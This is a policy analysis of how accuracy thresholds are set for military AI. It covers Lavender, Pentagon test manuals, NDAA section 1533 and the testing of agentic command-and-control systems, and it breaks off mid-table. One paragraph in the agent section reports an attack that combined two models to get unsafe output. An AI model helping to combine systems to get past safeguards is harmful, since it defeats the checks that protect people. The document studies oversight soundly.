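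*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes much of targeting law as open-textured, with a "reasonable commander" standard that leaves wide room for judgement. Woodcock, in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), adds that terms such as "excessive" gain meaning through practice and that AI can shape how commanders use their discretion. One risk is that 90 percent accuracy comes to seem reasonable mainly because a force has used it.

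There is also a dispute about who counts as a member of an armed group. The IDF treats members of Hamas's military wing as lawful targets. Under a narrower definition, only people whose continuing role is to fight count as members. The choice of definition changes which of the 300 names in the earlier example are correct, so lawyers would have to settle it before testers could calculate precision.

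Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the researcher Emelie Andersin argues that if the reports are accurate, checking only that a target is male cannot satisfy the principle of distinction. Her conditional argument is easier to defend while the facts are in dispute.

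Ben Daniel objects to reviewing attacks one at a time, which he thinks reveals almost nothing about the total harm once an army has thousands of targets. Geairon (2026), writing on a Red Cross blog, holds that existing rules already require forces to anticipate cumulative effects on civilian infrastructure. Either way, a commander who sees only the next name and its score lacks the information to judge the total harm.

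### A threshold in the hands of its users

If the officers' account is right, the organisation that wanted more targets also controlled the cut-off, the definition of an operative and the accuracy check. People quite far down the chain of command made some of these decisions. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

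Lavender is a reason to distrust thresholds that an operational command sets for itself, but it is a single disputed case, and no other command fought the same war under an externally set limit for comparison. It is also unclear whether the army chose 90 percent before the check or accepted it afterwards, and only a figure chosen beforehand could have stopped the system's use.

A common threshold would not necessarily have helped, because Lavender would have passed one that required 90 percent precision in a sample. A rule that tied approval to one cut-off and one written definition of an operative, and required a new sample whenever either changed, would have constrained the army more. It would also have been practical in wartime, since 30 analysts spending an hour per name could check 300 names in a ten-hour day.

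## Test manuals that leave thresholds to each programme

In the US military, independent testers are expected to check an AI system with data its developer has never seen. This guards against part of the problem the Israeli officers described, where the organisation that wanted more targets also ran the accuracy check. But DoD Manual 5000.101, which contains the Pentagon's main rules for operational testing of AI, covers what to measure without setting a minimum score, so each programme sets its own pass mark.

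### Four kinds of dataset

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers almost every AI-enabled or autonomous system that the Department of Defense buys, including missile defences and secret programmes. The department wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for that method are the most mature. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department plans to add both when test methods improve. Even so, test plans must already allow for "hallucinations", an error best known from generative models.

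Programmes have to manage four datasets:

| Dataset | Use | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers check progress and adjust settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Both sides assess the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge performance in realistic conditions | Testers only |

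The shared test set lets both sides confirm that they get the same result from the same model. The independent set has no examples in common with the other three. It should reflect realistic scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses in defence planning, and allow for faulty inputs. It should also mix conditions like those in the training data with new ones.

The manual does not give the proportions of that mix, and they can change the score a great deal. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in familiar conditions and 60 percent in new ones. Its recall is 88 percent if a fifth of the vehicles in the independent set are in new conditions, and 77.5 percent if half are. Two programmes could set the same 85 percent threshold and reach opposite verdicts on this detector.

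The department also wants the independent set to grow over time. This makes it more realistic, but a lower score next year may then mean only that the test has become harder. Testers could keep part of the set unchanged to check whether the system itself has become worse.

### What each programme has to decide

Testers must define criteria for whether a test is adequate, and the department offers two examples. One is diversity, meaning how much the test data differ from the training data. The other is whether the test data contain the same interactions between features as the place where the system will be used, which the Virginia researchers measured by counting combinations. A test can improve on the first criterion without improving much on the second. For example, adding pictures of vehicles in the Arctic would make a test more diverse if the training images came from the desert, but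 would reveal little about a mission in the jungle. The manual sets no required value for either criterion, and testers may choose other criteria.

Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift", but they choose the statistic and the alarm value. The programme manager must record what would trigger new tests after fielding, and testers must support ways of returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. A mine-hunting programme that followed these rules would have its alarm value on record, but it could still pick the customary 0.25 without working out how that would affect the number of missed mines.

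The manual requires the test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how the programme will derive others "tailored to unique system requirements and mission needs". An assessment of risk to the mission helps determine how much testing to do. MIL-STD-882E similarly requires more work on software that could cause worse accidents, but it provides a common matrix for all programmes, which the manual does not.

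Some requirements apply to every programme but have no numerical threshold. Testers have to consider whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it does something unintended. They also have to evaluate the system against five ethical principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, published two months later, lists only four, omitting "equitable", and says that measures for them "are not well established", which makes it hard to show that a programme has failed to meet them.

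The people who write requirements are supposed to set the thresholds, and developers repeat the training until the model meets them. According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, the Pentagon replaced its joint requirements system on 15 January 2026. The 2025 guidebook still explains AI requirements in terms of the old system, so some of its categories are out of date. The manual itself seems unchanged. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as late as 10 July 2026, lists it with its original date and no amendments.

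### From a mission to a threshold

The Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that the wrong metric "can be more harmful than using no metric at all". It asks testers to check that the measures used in training and evaluation fit the mission.

Suppose the Army wants a camera that warns truck crews of attack drones so they can switch on a jammer. The mission requires stopping at least 80 percent of the drones that attack a convoy. The drones fly at 30 metres per second and a crew needs 10 seconds to react, so the camera has to detect them at 300 metres or more. A detector that found 99 percent of drones, but only at 100 metres, would be useless because the crew would have about three seconds to react.

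The jammer stops 90 percent of drones if the crew turns it on in time. In trials, crews respond in time to 98 percent of warnings when there are no more than two false alarms an hour. The share of drones stopped is then

share stopped = recall at 300 metres × share of warnings answered in time × jammer success rate

and the recall that the mission needs is

recall ≥ 0.80 / (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.907, or about 91 percent

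False alarms have to be limited because crews who get 10 an hour start to ignore the system and respond in time to only 85 percent of warnings. Even if the detector found every drone, the crews would then stop only 76.5 percent of them (0.85 × 0.90) and fail the mission. If the camera takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a limit of two false alarms an hour means a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 18,000 images. A rate of 2 percent would produce 720 false alarms an hour.

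The same detector might also protect an airfield, where the aircraft are more valuable, the jammer is stronger, and a guard at a desk can check each warning on a second screen:

| | Convoy | Airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that the force must stop | 80% | 95% |
| Jammer success rate | 90% | 99% |
| Warnings answered in time | 98% | 98% |
| Recall needed | 91% | 98% |
| False alarms allowed per hour | 2 | 20 |

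A detector with 93 percent recall and one false alarm an hour is good enough for the convoy, and one with 98 percent recall and 15 false alarms an hour is good enough for the airfield, but neither is good enough for both. A programme could only find this out by doing the calculation for each use, which requires figures about crews and jammers that testing the model alone would not supply.

### Equal F1 scores

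A single score such as F1 would hide most of this. Suppose one detector has 95 percent recall and 60 percent precision on a test set, and another has 60 percent recall and 95 percent precision. Both have an F1 score of 0.74. If both stay within the convoy's limit on false alarms, the first stops 84 percent of drones and the second 53 percent.

An obvious remedy is to give recall more weight. The F2 score, a common variant, does so:

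F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

It ranks the two detectors correctly, at 0.85 and 0.65. But it would rank a third detector, with 85 percent recall and perfect precision, above both at 0.88. That detector would still fail the mission, because crews would stop only 76.5 percent of drones even if they answered every warning in time.

The department objects to F1 because some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable. Any score that combines the two lets a high value for one make up for a low value for the other, so a requirement needs a separate minimum for each. The department also wants testers to find out what balance the developer aimed for in training. If the developer trained the model to maximise F1, the model may have more precision than the convoy needs and too little recall.

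### As good as a human

A requirements writer might try to avoid these calculations by asking for a camera that detects drones "as well as a human lookout". The department considers such comparisons ambiguous, and their possible meanings can differ widely. In a hypothetical trial, five lookouts find 55, 70, 72, 78 and 90 percent of drones at 300 metres, an average of 73 percent. After six hours on duty, their average falls to 60 percent.

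The requirement could therefore mean 60, 73 or 90 percent. A supplier would favour 60 percent and a cautious buyer would favour 90. None of these is enough for the mission, because even a detector that equalled the best lookout would stop only 79 percent of drones.

The comparison also depends on the conditions of the trial, because people and models have trouble with different things. The lookouts might do better than the camera at dusk and worse at noon, so whoever schedules the trial could determine the result by choosing the time of day.

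Human performance is still useful for deciding whether a new system is an improvement. If tired lookouts with the same jammer stop about half of the drones, a camera that stops 75 percent would save trucks even though it fails the requirement, and a commander at war would be right to want it. It would make sense to record the human result next to the threshold, with the lookouts' hours and the conditions, and to let a senior official decide whether an improvement that falls short is worth fielding.

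### Trading a shortfall for a surplus

The convoy formula can also test the trades between thresholds that the department's guidebook allows.

Suppose a camera finds 88 percent of drones, three points below the convoy's threshold, but detects them at 450 metres. That gives the crew 15 seconds, enough to try a second jamming frequency if the first fails, which raises the jammer's success rate from 90 to 95 percent. The share of drones stopped is 0.88 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 82 percent, so the camera meets the mission requirement.

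Another camera also finds 88 percent of drones and raises only one false alarm a day. Its false-alarm rate is far better than the threshold requires, but this doesn't help enough, because crews who answered every warning would still stop only 79 percent of drones. The formula shows whether beating a threshold by a wide margin helps enough, which a count of thresholds passed and failed would not.

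Officials can abuse trades if they make them after seeing the results. An official whose programme is late can usually find some attribute on which the system did better than planned. Programmes can limit this by writing down the formula before testing, though its inputs can still be wrong. For example, the first camera passes only if the jammer's success rate with a second frequency is at least about 93 percent. At 92 percent, the camera stops 79 percent of drones and fails.

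The programme could avoid trades altogether by setting one threshold for the mission, such as 80 percent of drones stopped, and letting suppliers meet it however they like, but verifying that threshold would be expensive. If a system truly stops 82 percent of drones, testers would need about 2,400 mock attacks to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it exceeds 80 percent. Separate thresholds for the camera, crew and jammer let testers use cheaper trials for each part, but testers must then assume that the parts will work together as the formula predicts.

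### Systems that act without a crew

If the camera switched on the jammer by itself, the thresholds would change again. A recall of 89 percent (0.80 / 0.90) would be enough, because the crew would not have to respond. But each false alarm would now jam radio signals around the convoy, perhaps including its own, so the limit on false alarms would depend on how long the convoy could go without its radios.

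The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers military systems that act physically and independently, but not decision aids that only advise a person. The department finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It also observes that responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A tester who accepts a vague requirement therefore takes on a decision that an operator used to make in the field.

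The guidebook offers methods but does not require them. One method is to certify a system for particular tasks, which suits mission-specific thresholds because the same vehicle could be cleared to follow a road but not to cross a river. Another is to use human performance standards, despite the problems the department described seven months earlier. The department admits that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

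The Pentagon's AI office divides the work by level. CDAO (2024) published four frameworks, which map neatly onto the invented programme:

| Framework | What testers might measure for the convoy |
|---|---|
| Model | Recall at 300 metres and false alarms per hour |
| Human-systems integration | Share of warnings that crews answer in time |
| Systems integration | Whether each warning reaches the crew and the jammer works alongside the radios |
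| Operational | Share of attacking drones stopped |

A programme needs evidence at all four levels, because a good result at one does not guarantee a good result at the next. CDAO described the frameworks as a first step, with more detailed guidebooks to follow. The frameworks help a programme identify where it lacks a threshold, but the programme still has to work out what that threshold should be.

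### Rules elsewhere

Britain's Ministry of Defence also relies mainly on process. Under JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, defence organisations name senior officers responsible for AI, and teams are expected to assess and manage the risks of their own projects. The directive puts more weight on who is answerable than the American manual does, but gives less detail on datasets and test measures. Naming an officer gives somebody a reason to ask how a threshold was chosen, though it does not make the threshold correct.

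The White House budget office also tells US federal agencies to test proposed AI before awarding a contract, using data that the vendor cannot see, and to keep monitoring it afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing. But it can reject a system based on a test only if it already knows what score it needs, so it would have to do the calculation for the convoy before suppliers compete.

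### The work that tailoring takes

Setting a threshold for the convoy took a page of arithmetic, but getting the inputs and testing against the threshold would take far more work. Suppose a camera's true recall is 95 percent. Testers would need about 280 drone flights to have about an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its recall is above 91 percent. Separate results for day and night in each of three terrains would require nearly 1,700 flights in total. Testing against the airfield's threshold of 98 percent would take about 1,000 flights in each condition, even for a camera that truly finds 99 percent of drones.

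Crews would also have to spend days in trucks responding to real and false warnings. Their units may not want to release them, and volunteers who know they are in a trial will probably pay more attention than a tired driver on a quiet road. If the developer retrains the model, testers have to repeat the flights, though they may be able to keep the crew and jammer results.

Access to data is another obstacle. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting training data and trained models to the testers, but a supplier may regard them as trade secrets. The department suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the government can compare the price of access with the testing it would save. Sometimes the government cannot run the model separately from the rest of the system, so testers have to infer the model's weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole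 system, which usually takes more trials. Biometric Update reported that officials working on Maven told Congress's auditors they had found it hard to judge which data rights they would need.

GAO interviewed officials from five federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, and listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the main challenges in buying AI. Biometric Update attributes the difficulty partly to how widely AI systems vary, which is also the reason for tailoring thresholds to each programme. Independent oversight is also limited. In February 2026, the Pentagon's operational test office had only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes on its oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

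Programmes do not always seem to follow the guidance they have. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the same auditors on Pentagon AI projects, some of them meant to recognise targets and see through camouflage. Officials said the projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. A programme that skips general guidance is unlikely to spend weeks measuring how truck crews respond to false alarms. However, the guidelines cover much more than testing, so the report is only indirect evidence about thresholds.

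Programmes could share some of the cost. The manual requires a model card, which briefly describes what a model can do and where it fails, and a data card, which describes how its data were collected. If the convoy programme recorded its flights and reported recall by distance and lighting, the airfield programme could reuse much of that evidence and test only its own camera positions, guards and jammer. A small programme without such evidence, or the money to collect it, may copy the threshold from an earlier contract, even if that contract was for a different mission.

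## The 2025 US law ordering a common assessment framework

The Pentagon's manuals let each programme choose its own pass mark, but Congress has ordered the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models. The order is in section 1533 of the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The Pentagon must write department-wide performance standards and test procedures, and decide how the level of assessment should vary with the risk of each use.

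### What the Pentagon must do, and when

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, puts the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of a "Cross-Functional Team". Its members come from the armed services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the research and purchasing offices. The team must write a "standardized assessment framework" for the AI models the department uses now, and guidelines for evaluating models it may use later.

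Besides performance standards and test procedures, the framework must cover documentation, ethical principles, security and how long a validation lasts. It must also include a way to reuse assessments by other federal agencies.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name "functional leads", organisations that each take charge of AI in one area of work |
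| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after handing its duties to a successor |

When choosing functional leads, the Pentagon must consider whether candidates can establish assessment standards. Congress therefore seems to have expected standards to differ between areas such as logistics and intelligence. The law names only one lead, the chief digital and AI officer, who covers business systems, and it lets the Pentagon choose the leads for weapons and sensors.

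Public sources don't show whether the Pentagon set up the team by 1 June 2026. This lack of information is only weak evidence that it missed the deadline, because the law requires only a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found a similar lack of public information about a separate committee on advanced AI, which the Pentagon was supposed to establish by 1 April.

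### One procedure, several levels

The team must identify suitable assessment levels for model performance according to "ultimate use case-based risk". Every programme could then document and test its model the same way, but software that nominates targets would be assessed at a higher level than software that sorts maintenance records. This is close to a risk-tiered threshold, but the law does not define "level", which could mean a minimum score or just an amount of testing, as in the software rules of MIL-STD-882E.

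Suppose a system nominates targets for strikes and 70 percent of its nominations are correct. A test on 100 nominations would typically put its precision between 61 and 79 percent. A more demanding test on 3,000 would narrow the range to between about 68 and 72 percent, but nobody would have to reject the system unless the level also included a minimum score. If the minimum were 98 percent, the system would fail either test.

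Another open question is how broad a "use case" is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, defines it as a specific scenario where people employ AI, and gives Maven as an example. One level for all of Maven would act as a common threshold for searching and striking, in both desert and jungle. If officials instead treated strike nominations in the Philippines as a separate use case, the level would be nearly mission-specific. The Pentagon could therefore comply with section 1533 by setting levels almost anywhere between common and mission-specific.

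The word "ultimate" suggests that the risk depends on what people finally do with a model's output. The team must also create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses. Reviewers could then catch a unit that starts using a mapping detector for strikes, provided the unit reports the change.

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major systems but does not require them to pass, so a system could do badly and stay in use unless the framework adds a consequence. The older law on operational testing goes further by holding back full production of a major weapon until the testing is complete. ARI, an advocacy group, welcomes Section 1533 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* because it will create "mandatory assessment and oversight requirements".

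Basumallik and colleagues find it understandable that Congress left out numerical thresholds, since a number in a statute can quickly go out of date and is hard to change. They would have liked more guidance on terms such as use-case-based risk. This seems right, because a definition of "level" would not go out of date when a better detector was developed.

### Systems with fewer than 500 users

The compulsory assessments cover only a "major artificial intelligence system", which has to meet three conditions:

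- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would seriously harm operations, assets or people.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own administration.

The definition also excludes systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing and has not deployed. This leaves out the X-62A, the experimental fighter.

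The floor of 500 users has odd effects on weapons and sensors. All the systems in this table except Maven are invented:

| System | Users per year | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | More than 100,000 | Yes |
| Chatbot for personnel records | 50,000 | Yes |
| Drone-warning cameras on 150 trucks, four users per truck | 600 | Yes |
| The same cameras on 60 trucks | 240 | No |
| Software that lists suspected militants for one intelligence unit | 200 | No |
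| 2,000 munitions that choose their own targets, with 40 launch operators | 40 | No |

The number of users is a poor measure of risk. The intelligence unit's software could put thousands of people on a target list, as Lavender reportedly did, while a mistake by the chatbot might only delay someone's leave. The floor also makes autonomous weapons less likely to be assessed, because a weapon that needs fewer people to run it has fewer users. The Navy's mine-hunting models could be exempt too, depending on how many sailors review their detections.

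The law does not define "user" either. If soldiers riding in a truck count as users because its camera protects them, the cameras on 60 trucks might reach 500 users. A recogniser sealed inside a missile might also fail the first condition if officials do not regard the missile as an information system.

Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people, and that small or experimental systems are arguably the frontier of the Pentagon's AI work. They want Congress to ask how the department will assess these systems. The law partly covers small systems, because the team must write its framework for the models the department uses, with no minimum number of users. But the law sets no deadline for applying the framework to small systems.

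### Intelligence agencies and the 2027 bill

A separate part of the 2026 act deals with intelligence agencies. Section 6603 orders policies for testing standards for common uses of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The standards must cover nine qualities, including performance, safety, fairness, "appropriateness" and "trustworthiness". Testers have no agreed metric for appropriateness, though they can express a detector's performance as recall and a false-positive rate.

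The two sets of standards may overlap. The imagery agency NGA belongs to both the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, so a Maven detector it manages could be subject to the section 1533 framework, the intelligence standards and NGA's own accreditation. Reusing evidence would save work, but the detector could still pass one and fail another.

Two sections of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would add to these rules. Section 1512 would require a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI on platforms that several parts of the department share, but not on platforms for a single programme or mission. The chief digital and AI officer would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system. A registry would track each version's performance, and existing test rules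 would still apply, but the section's required metrics all measure time. Section 1533 is not on its list of related frameworks, though the list is not exhaustive.

Section 1513 of the same bill is more relevant to targeting. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. Officials would sort systems into categories by factors such as mission, autonomy and consequences of use, and testing would have to be "commensurate with mission risk and operational consequence". The section sets no minimum number of users, so it would cover both the target-list software and the munitions in the table. It goes further than section 1533 by requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress twice a year which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. It also sets no numerical threshold.

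Neither House section was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers published versions that day and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final rules on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the early drafts. The Senate committee's own draft had described those rules in much more detail than the House's.

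### Orders to move faster

The Pentagon has to write its framework while under orders to adopt AI more quickly. On 9 January 2026, three weeks after section 1533 became law, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also lets officials waive test requirements. For comparison, NGA's accreditation process for computer vision models takes 90 days.

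A department memo cannot override a statute, so the waiver power does not remove the duty to assess major systems by 2028 or the legal bar on full production before operational testing. But the department's test manuals are its own policy, and the new framework will be too. Unless Congress writes the framework's requirements into law, officials may be able to waive the ones that slow them down.

President Trump added two deadlines in a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to revise its buying processes so that it could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The 120 days ended in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues note that it is unclear whether or how the department will coordinate the buying review with the team's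 guidelines. If it does not, programmes could sign contracts that lack the data rights or test access that the framework later requires.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the results independently because Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the operational test office in 2025. However, Section 1507 of the 2026 act stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless it first sends Congress a certification. The negotiated text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on deputy directors for the test office and another on an alternative test pathway for designated programmes.

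### The case for speed and the replies

Hegseth's strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and troops have to fight with worse tools while they wait for better ones. The Pentagon has also cited speed to defend its August 2025 decision to move the AI office, which used to report to the deputy secretary, under the research chief. Some analysts feared this would sideline the office, but its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, said the change had let it "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

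Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how long the force will use the system. Suppose drones attack a force's convoys 40 times a month and its present defences stop half of them. A new camera would probably raise the share to 80 percent, but there is a one-in-five chance that it has a hidden fault and would stop only 20 percent. The force could field the camera now, or test it for a month and then keep whichever defence is better:

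field now: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, or 27.2 drones a month

after testing: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, or 29.6 drones a month

During the month of testing, the old defences stop 20 drones, 7.2 fewer than expected with the new camera. After that, the force stops 2.4 more drones a month than it would have without the test. Testing therefore leads to more drones being stopped overall only if the force uses the result for more than three months. If a new model replaces the camera every month, the Pentagon's argument is correct. But a one-week test that found the same fault would make up for its delay in about three weeks, so making the test faster would be better than waiving it.

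The calculation assumes that nobody notices the fault once the camera is in use. Truck crews probably would notice, because drones would hit their trucks, and they could go back to the old defences. That makes early fielding more attractive. An analyst whose detector misses tanks, or a navy whose detector misses mines, may never find out. The case for fielding first is strongest where errors are obvious and easy to reverse, and weakest for strike nominations, where a wrong nomination may kill someone before anybody notices.

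GAO replies that responsible development helps troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently", so care can also save time. Maven's first users in Somalia disconnected software that did not work, which supports this point. Basumallik and colleagues criticise the strategy for seeming to put speed above everything else, but they also think Congress gave the assessment team too long. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, but the first compulsory assessments are not due until two years after the law passed. Section 1533 also treats assessment as compatible with speed, since its stated purpose includes enabling the "rapid development or procurement" of models.

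### Who will do the assessments

In an October audit, GAO examined how the Pentagon carries out its responsible AI policy, which is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy. The AI office writes the guidance, and the armed services and agencies apply it to their own projects. Section 1533 divides the work in a similar way, since a central team writes the framework and functional leads may set standards for their own areas. The auditors found that the AI office had problems with staffing and collaboration.

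The office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that the division's job was to speed up adoption by removing policy barriers and building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current restructuring. A working council meant to coordinate the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

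The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, before section 1533 became law, so it describes conditions before the new framework.

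The auditors recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both. The division is separate from the section 1533 team, which can draw on people from across the department. But the same officer is in charge of both groups, and the division has the kind of expertise the team will need.

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If only a tenth of those are major systems, the department will have about 38 to assess. A team that waited for the finished framework would have seven months to assess them, or more than five a month. With so few specialists, the team would be tempted to apply one set of scores to many systems, because working out how serious errors would be in each use takes much longer.

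## Testing AI agents in command and control

The Pentagon is deploying AI agents while it writes its common framework, and established test methods do not fit agents well. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. The agents in this section run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Testers can mark a vehicle detector right or wrong because it gives one answer per image. But an agent asked how to stop an enemy convoy might query three databases, hand part of the work to a second agent, and return a plan that is not in any answer key.

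### Agent Network and its promised tests

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for command and control, the work of directing military forces. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office runs the project with three regional commands, including the one for the Pacific. It aims to embed agents in systems such as the Maven Smart System, Federal News Network reported, and plans to deploy the first targeting agents within a year.

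The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But an agent can still influence targeting through the reports it reads and the options it presents, because a commander may not consider an option that the agent left out.

US Central Command has already used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that May that the question was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. The strike totals from Iran do not show whether it works, because they leave out errors.

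The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network but named no measure or threshold. Its manual on operational testing offers little help because it excludes generative AI. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and by mid-August had said nothing about their status. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official outside the programme said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge.

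### Assumptions that agents weaken

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support promises like these. They screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed a dozen people who work on military testing, defence buying, AI evaluation or policy. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system under test.

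They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. Four are directly relevant to thresholds: behaviour has known bounds, behaviour is repeatable, evidence stays current, and testers can learn about the whole system from its parts. The other four are that testers know the inputs in advance, the set of connected systems is fixed, the objective stays the same, and a person can supervise effectively.

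Testers cannot try every possible behaviour, so they group similar ones and test a sample from each group. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reassigns military units. In one case it moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and in another it removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are single-unit reassignments, so a tester might put them in the same group and sample only the harmless one. A 95 percent pass rate for that group would then provide little evidence about the dangerous case.

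Repeatability matters because testers treat repeated trials as samples from one stable process. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and in an agent each answer affects the next step. Two planning staffs could therefore give the same agent the same problem and get different plans, even if neither staff made a mistake.

Test evidence normally stays valid until somebody changes the system, but an agent with memory can change without a new software version. In another of their examples, an agent tracks ships for a naval task group and passes its picture from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own inferences, which the officer taking over cannot tell apart from observations. The agent now behaves differently from when it passed the test, but nothing in the configuration records would prompt a retest.

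Testing parts separately works when engineers know how the parts will interact. Agents often pass work to each other in ordinary language, so each one's input depends on what another happened to write. Three agents might separately plan supplies, strikes and surveillance, each sensibly but for a different date. The fault appears only when somebody combines the plans. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

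These are good reasons to doubt a single score, but the study did not measure how much the problems matter in practice. It inferred them from descriptions of test methods and agents, without testing a military agent. It also acknowledges that classified programmes may have solved some of them.

### From a step to a mission

A high success rate per step can still mean many failed missions. If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the mission, then

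mission success rate over n steps = pⁿ

With a per-step success rate of p = 0.99 and 20 steps, the probability of mission success is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so nearly one mission in five fails. To succeed in 90 percent of missions, the agent would need a per-step rate of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5 percent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level s:

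number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step mission. At 99.9 percent, it has about the same chance of completing a 693-step mission. A gain of less than one percentage point on a single-step test can therefore make missions ten times as long feasible at the same success rate.

In practice, an error at one step can make errors at later steps more likely. In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this part of the experiment fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then put false totals into the conversation history, and accuracy on later turns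 fell as the share of errors rose. Accuracy also fell somewhat in long conversations whose history contained no errors.

Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Newer models may well do better, so testers should measure how earlier mistakes affect each model.

Dependence can also raise the mission success rate. All four agents in this invented example start from the same 99 percent figure:

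| What happens over 20 steps | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 99% chance of success | 82% |
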